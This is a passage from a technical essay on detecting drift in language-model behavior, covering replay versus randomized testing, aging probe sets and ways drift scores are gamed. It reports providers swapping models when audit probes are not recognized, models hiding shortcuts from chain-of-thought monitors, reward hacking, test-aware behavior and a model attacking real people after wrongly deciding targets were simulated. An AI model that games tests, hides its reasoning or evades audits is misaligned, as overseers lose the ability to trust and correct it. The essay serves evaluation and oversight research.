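The new model would look better in a replay of any fixed mix that includes difficult requests, while the old one would look better if users were randomly assigned. Both results are correct, because replay compares the models on the same prompts and random assignment also includes the effect each model has on what people ask. Replay is more relevant for detecting a change in the model itself. The results of a randomized test should at least be broken down by type of request.

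Hannah Li also proves that both methods must rank the same model higher if the difference on the old model's prompts is at least as large as the total variation distance between the two workloads, multiplied by the gap between the new model's best and worst topics. In the second round of the email example, this product is 7/9 × 20 = 15.6 points, and the new model's lead on the old prompts is only 4.4 points, so the two rankings can differ. In the original refusal example, the product is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 points, so that shift in topics could not reverse a difference of 4 points measured on the old prompts. The calculation misses shifts within a topic, so it is less reliable when the topics are broad.

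There is some evidence that users react to a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined the opening prompts of about 140,000 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users. Most people settled into a few habitual phrasings within a handful of sessions, but they began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Users chose when to switch, so some may have switched because they already wanted to experiment. Habits can also hide an improvement, because people who have learned that a model is bad at something stop asking for it, and neither replay nor a short randomized test will contain many such requests.

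With random assignment, each user should stay with one version, because a person who alternates between two models carries habits from one to the other. A user's first message after assignment is the only one the assigned model can't have influenced. Comparing only the responses to first messages therefore removes the feedback between user and model, but it misses faults that appear only in long conversations. Longer conversations don't necessarily give more precise estimates. In a simple linear model of the feedback, Hannah Li found that the variance of the estimated difference grows with every turn if users and the model react to each other strongly enough.

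When a long conversation is replayed, the new model continues from answers that the old one wrote, so it may imitate their style or carry over their mistakes. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, so this problem may be small for the kinds of misbehavior OpenAI tracked.

### System prompts, tools and documents

A model receives the system prompt and any documents that a search tool adds, as well as the user's message. A new system prompt counts as a change in P(y|x) if x means only the user's message, but as a change in the input if x means everything the model receives. A customer who cares about the whole service should use the first definition, and a developer looking for a fault in the weights should use the second.

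To find the cause, one can test two versions of the weights with two versions of the system prompt. Running the same messages through all four combinations shows the effect of each part and whether they interact. When the model is given retrieved documents, the log should include the text it received. Replaying that text tests only the model, while a fresh search also tests the search tool. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) applies the idea of switching mechanisms to whole machine learning systems, where the cause may be as mundane as a failed data-processing job that fills a column with blanks.

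Tool calls that change things are harder to replay. An agent can't safely repeat its file edits on a live system, and the files may have changed since the original session. When Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, they therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the judge may have missed flaws that another model or a person would notice. Replay also matters most when the new model takes a different path from the original session, but the original session then helps the simulator less.

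### Probe sets that age

A fixed probe set keeps changes in the prompts from affecting the comparison, but its prompts gradually become less like those that users send. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested the effect of this by having recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. The misbehavior rates in these answers correlated at 0.65 with those in live traffic. Forecasts from WildChat had errors 1.86 times as large as forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations, which is surprisingly good for such old prompts.

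The old conversations did much worse for six kinds of misbehavior connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That can't be the typical error, because the average across all eight of their misalignment categories, including these six, was a factor of only 3.6. The two figures must use different kinds of average, and a few extreme cases probably produced the larger one. Still, it makes sense that old prompts fail here, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

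The classifier that supplies the weights for reweighting can also show when the probe set is out of date. If it easily separates the probes from this month's live prompts, the probe set no longer resembles the workload. The prompts it most confidently labels as live are good candidates for new probes.

If the old version is no longer available, new probes can only measure changes from the current version onward. Suppose refusals rise 1 point from version A to version B on the old probes, and 2 points from B to C on the new ones. Adding these to get 3 points mixes two workloads, and the true change from A to C might not be 3 points on either set of probes. Keeping a core of old probes permanently allows a direct comparison of A and C, but only on the kinds of prompts people used to send.

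## How can a drift score be gamed?

A drift score can stay low because the model's behavior hasn't changed, or because something has interfered with the measurement. A provider may answer an auditor's probes with the advertised model and everyone else's requests with a cheaper one. A developer may train a model to keep the score low, or use the score to choose between versions. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Only the provider's substitution requires an intent to deceive, and a defense against one problem often does nothing about the others.

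### Providers that recognize an audit

Many audits use published or repeated prompts, and Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognize them. It could then answer those prompts with the genuine model and give other customers the substitute. The drift score would stay at the noise floor, however many responses the auditor collected. Even if the provider recognized only 90 of 100 prompts, the average distance would be about a tenth of what it would be if the provider recognized none.

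A provider could also use the substitute for only some requests, and for fewer when the traffic resembles an audit. This dilutes the change, as happened when Anthropic accidentally misrouted some requests. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. The models Cai and colleagues questioned could name their family and developer but not reliably their size or precision, and a system prompt with a false identity made even the names much less reliable.

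The cheapest monitors are probably the easiest to recognize. Chauvin and colleagues' methods send the same very short prompts every day, which few ordinary customers do. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test is harder to recognize, but it needs public weights.

Auditors can guard against gaming by keeping the probes private and replacing them regularly. But outsiders can't check a result without seeing the probes, and each probe stays private only until the auditor sends it to the provider.

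Replacing the probes makes results harder to compare over time. If the baseline model can still answer the new probes, the auditor only has to collect the extra responses. If it can't, the auditor has to compare averages over different prompts. Pairing by prompt gave a standard error of 2.4 words in the earlier example, which had 600 prompts and one response to each. Suppose that average response length also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 200 words. Comparing two different sets of 600 prompts then gives a standard error of 11.8 words, and the smallest change that the auditor would detect 80% of the time rises from 6.9 words to 33. Restoring the old precision would take about 23 times as many prompts.

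Replacing a quarter of the probes each month is a compromise, since consecutive months still share three quarters of them. But after four months none of the original probes are left, so the total drift has to be calculated by adding up the monthly changes, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and each monthly change has a standard error of 1 point, the total after a year has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

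An auditor with access to the baseline can also send old and new probes to the endpoint on the same day. If the endpoint matches the baseline on the old probes but not on similar new ones, the provider may be treating the known probes differently.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can sign a statement of which program and weights it has loaded, so customers might not have to infer the model from its text. Cai and colleagues consider this promising. It slows large models down less than a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which slows them considerably. However, providers have to adopt the hardware, and customers have to trust its manufacturer. The signature also doesn't show how the model behaves, so it doesn't help if the developer or the model itself is gaming the score.

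### Choosing and training models by their scores

Suppose a developer has ten candidate updates and releases the one with the lowest drift score. If all ten have a true score of 10 and each measurement has a standard error of 2, the chosen update will score about 6.9 on average. The developer has done nothing dishonest, but the score is almost a third too low. Measuring the chosen update again with fresh probes and responses would bring the expected score back to 10.

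If the candidates differ in ways that the score misses, selection favors those changes, and fresh measurements don't help. Pimentel and colleagues found that scores based on embedding clusters hardly respond to some surface features of a text, and noted that this suggests ways to game them. Judges can be gamed too. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues got an 86.5% win rate on a popular benchmark by giving the same meaningless answer to every question.

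Training on a score is riskier than selecting by it, because training can produce changes that no person would think of. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

Developers already use one drift score, the KL divergence, in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's ratings to score responses, and the language model then learns to write responses with high scores. The reward model makes mistakes, so the training usually maximizes

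average reward − β × KL(new‖baseline)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the baseline. The hope is that a model that stays close to the baseline can't exploit the reward model's mistakes very much.

But a small KL divergence doesn't put a limit on harm. Suppose the baseline gives a certain dangerous response one time in a million, and training makes it more common while the other responses keep their relative shares. The divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

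| New probability of the dangerous response | Cases per million responses | KL(new‖baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 |

At 1%, the response is 10,000 times as common as before, yet the divergence is only

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08

The model that went from 90% river metaphors to 50% scores 0.51 nats in the same direction, more than six times as much, although that change is harmless. Even if the dangerous response had started at one in a billion, raising it to 1% would add only 0.15 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

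A small KL divergence limits how much more common any kind of response can become. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so with a divergence of 0.08, no kind of response can have become more than 20 percentage points more common. But this limit doesn't measure how bad the new responses are, and advice that could kill someone is far too common even at 1% of responses.

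### Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's result

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward model. They wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true usefulness and X is the error. Whether the penalty protects depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

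If the baseline's rewards are heavy-tailed, there is provably a model that reaches any given average reward, however high, while staying within any given limit on the KL divergence, however low. One can construct such a model by raising the combined probability of the responses with a reward above t to c/t. These responses then add about c or more to the average reward, whatever the value of t. The table uses c = 10 and a baseline probability of a reward above t of 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

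| Reward threshold (t) | New probability of a higher reward | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

The heavy-tailed case in the top row is the one-in-a-million response described earlier. Further down, the responses become rarer and more extreme, and the KL divergence needed for the same gain in reward falls toward zero, whereas with light tails it stays at about 10.

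If usefulness is light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors dominate the reward, almost all of the gain in reward comes from errors. Average reward can then grow without limit while average usefulness ends up no higher than the baseline's. The proof for language models also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent of usefulness.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if usefulness and errors are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes average usefulness grow without limit. They acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

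The negative result shows only that bad models with a low divergence exist, and training may not produce one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, and a bounded reward would rule out the problem. The two open reward models they tested also seemed to have light tails. They searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So the result is more a warning about future reward signals than an explanation of current failures. They also argue, without a proof, that training under a fixed KL limit is dangerous because, once rare exploits bring in most of the reward, the quality of ordinary responses can fall with little loss of reward.

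### Penalizing the evidence

Training can also remove the evidence that a score relies on. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to pass a test with a shortcut instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The frequency of hacking-related terms, used to measure open discussion of shortcuts, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

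This was a small run and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, the figures look like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
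|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

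A penalty on distance from the baseline may have a similar effect. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a 2026 experiment by Black and colleagues in which KL penalties led to unfaithful reasoning, meaning text that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. This may be because the penalty kept the reasoning close to the baseline's while the model's actions changed.

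The usual defense is to keep measures that detect misbehavior out of training. *The Most Forbidden Technique* recommends training only on the final output and never on the method used to check it. This gives up a useful training signal. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, a second model that read the agent's reasoning detected shortcuts far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Adding this monitor to the training reward made agents more capable and better aligned under light optimization pressure, but under enough pressure they learned to hide their intent.

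The rule is also hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes several such accidents at Anthropic (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that later models could inherit the habit of hiding their reasoning if developers begin training them on text from the affected models. It adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on CoT monitoring, so preventing such accidents was not a top priority.

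Choosing releases by a detection measure is a weak form of training on it, so a developer should reserve at least one measure for occasional final checks. Using several measures that work in different ways also helps. An update that barely changes an embedding distance may still change the tokens, the refusal rate or the impression a person gets from reading random responses. In Google's run, the reasoning seemed to improve while the solutions got worse, and comparing the two exposed the problem. Additional measures cost more to run and either produce more false alarms or require stricter thresholds. Someone also has to decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

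### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examine transcripts of behavioral tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the shares of transcripts that reached 6:

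| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. But cheema objects that Anthropic's card gives little information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

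Other experiments measure the effect, which can be in either direction. The most direct comparison is in Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied OpenAI's tests of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models examined did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so some of the failures probably came from misreading the test.

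Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when it was told it was being tested. In a quick experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), models worked on a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This sentence hints at what the test measures, which may be why it had an effect. The table gives the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut.

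| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Change between versions | −23 points | −46 points |

The measured improvement from one version to the next is twice as large when the prompt announces a test. This result is tentative and comes from one task and one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most "telling" of the changes tried in an earlier post. It still illustrates a problem with fixed probe sets. If the newer version is more likely to treat the probes as a test, its reaction to the test looks like drift. Much of the effect cancels out when both versions are equally likely to do so and react in the same way.

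Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes shortcuts in 30% of tasks that seem real and 10% of those that seem to be tests. If it recognizes 20% of the probes as tests, the measured rate is 26%. If an update raises recognition to 70%, the measured rate falls to 16%, although the model's behavior on real tasks hasn't changed. If the model instead took more shortcuts in apparent tests, the same update would make its behavior seem to get worse. A fixed probe set could also end up in a later model's training data, which might make the probes easier for that model to recognize.

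A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be an excuse for bad behavior. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, without valid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An auditor who discarded every response that mentioned a test would lose this evidence.

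One way to measure the problem is to run each probe with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did. This doubles the number of runs, and the version without them may still look artificial. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability affected whether it gamed a task, so it may be worth varying those beliefs too.

A better defense is to draw probes from real use, as OpenAI does when it replays ChatGPT conversations, and to check the results against live behavior. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Using real conversations requires careful privacy protection and access that outside auditors rarely have. Rare behavior also takes far more responses to find in real use than in a test. A 95% chance of seeing even one live case of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking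 takes about 8,500 responses, while eight runs are enough at Fable 5.2's 34% rate in peralice's artificial task.
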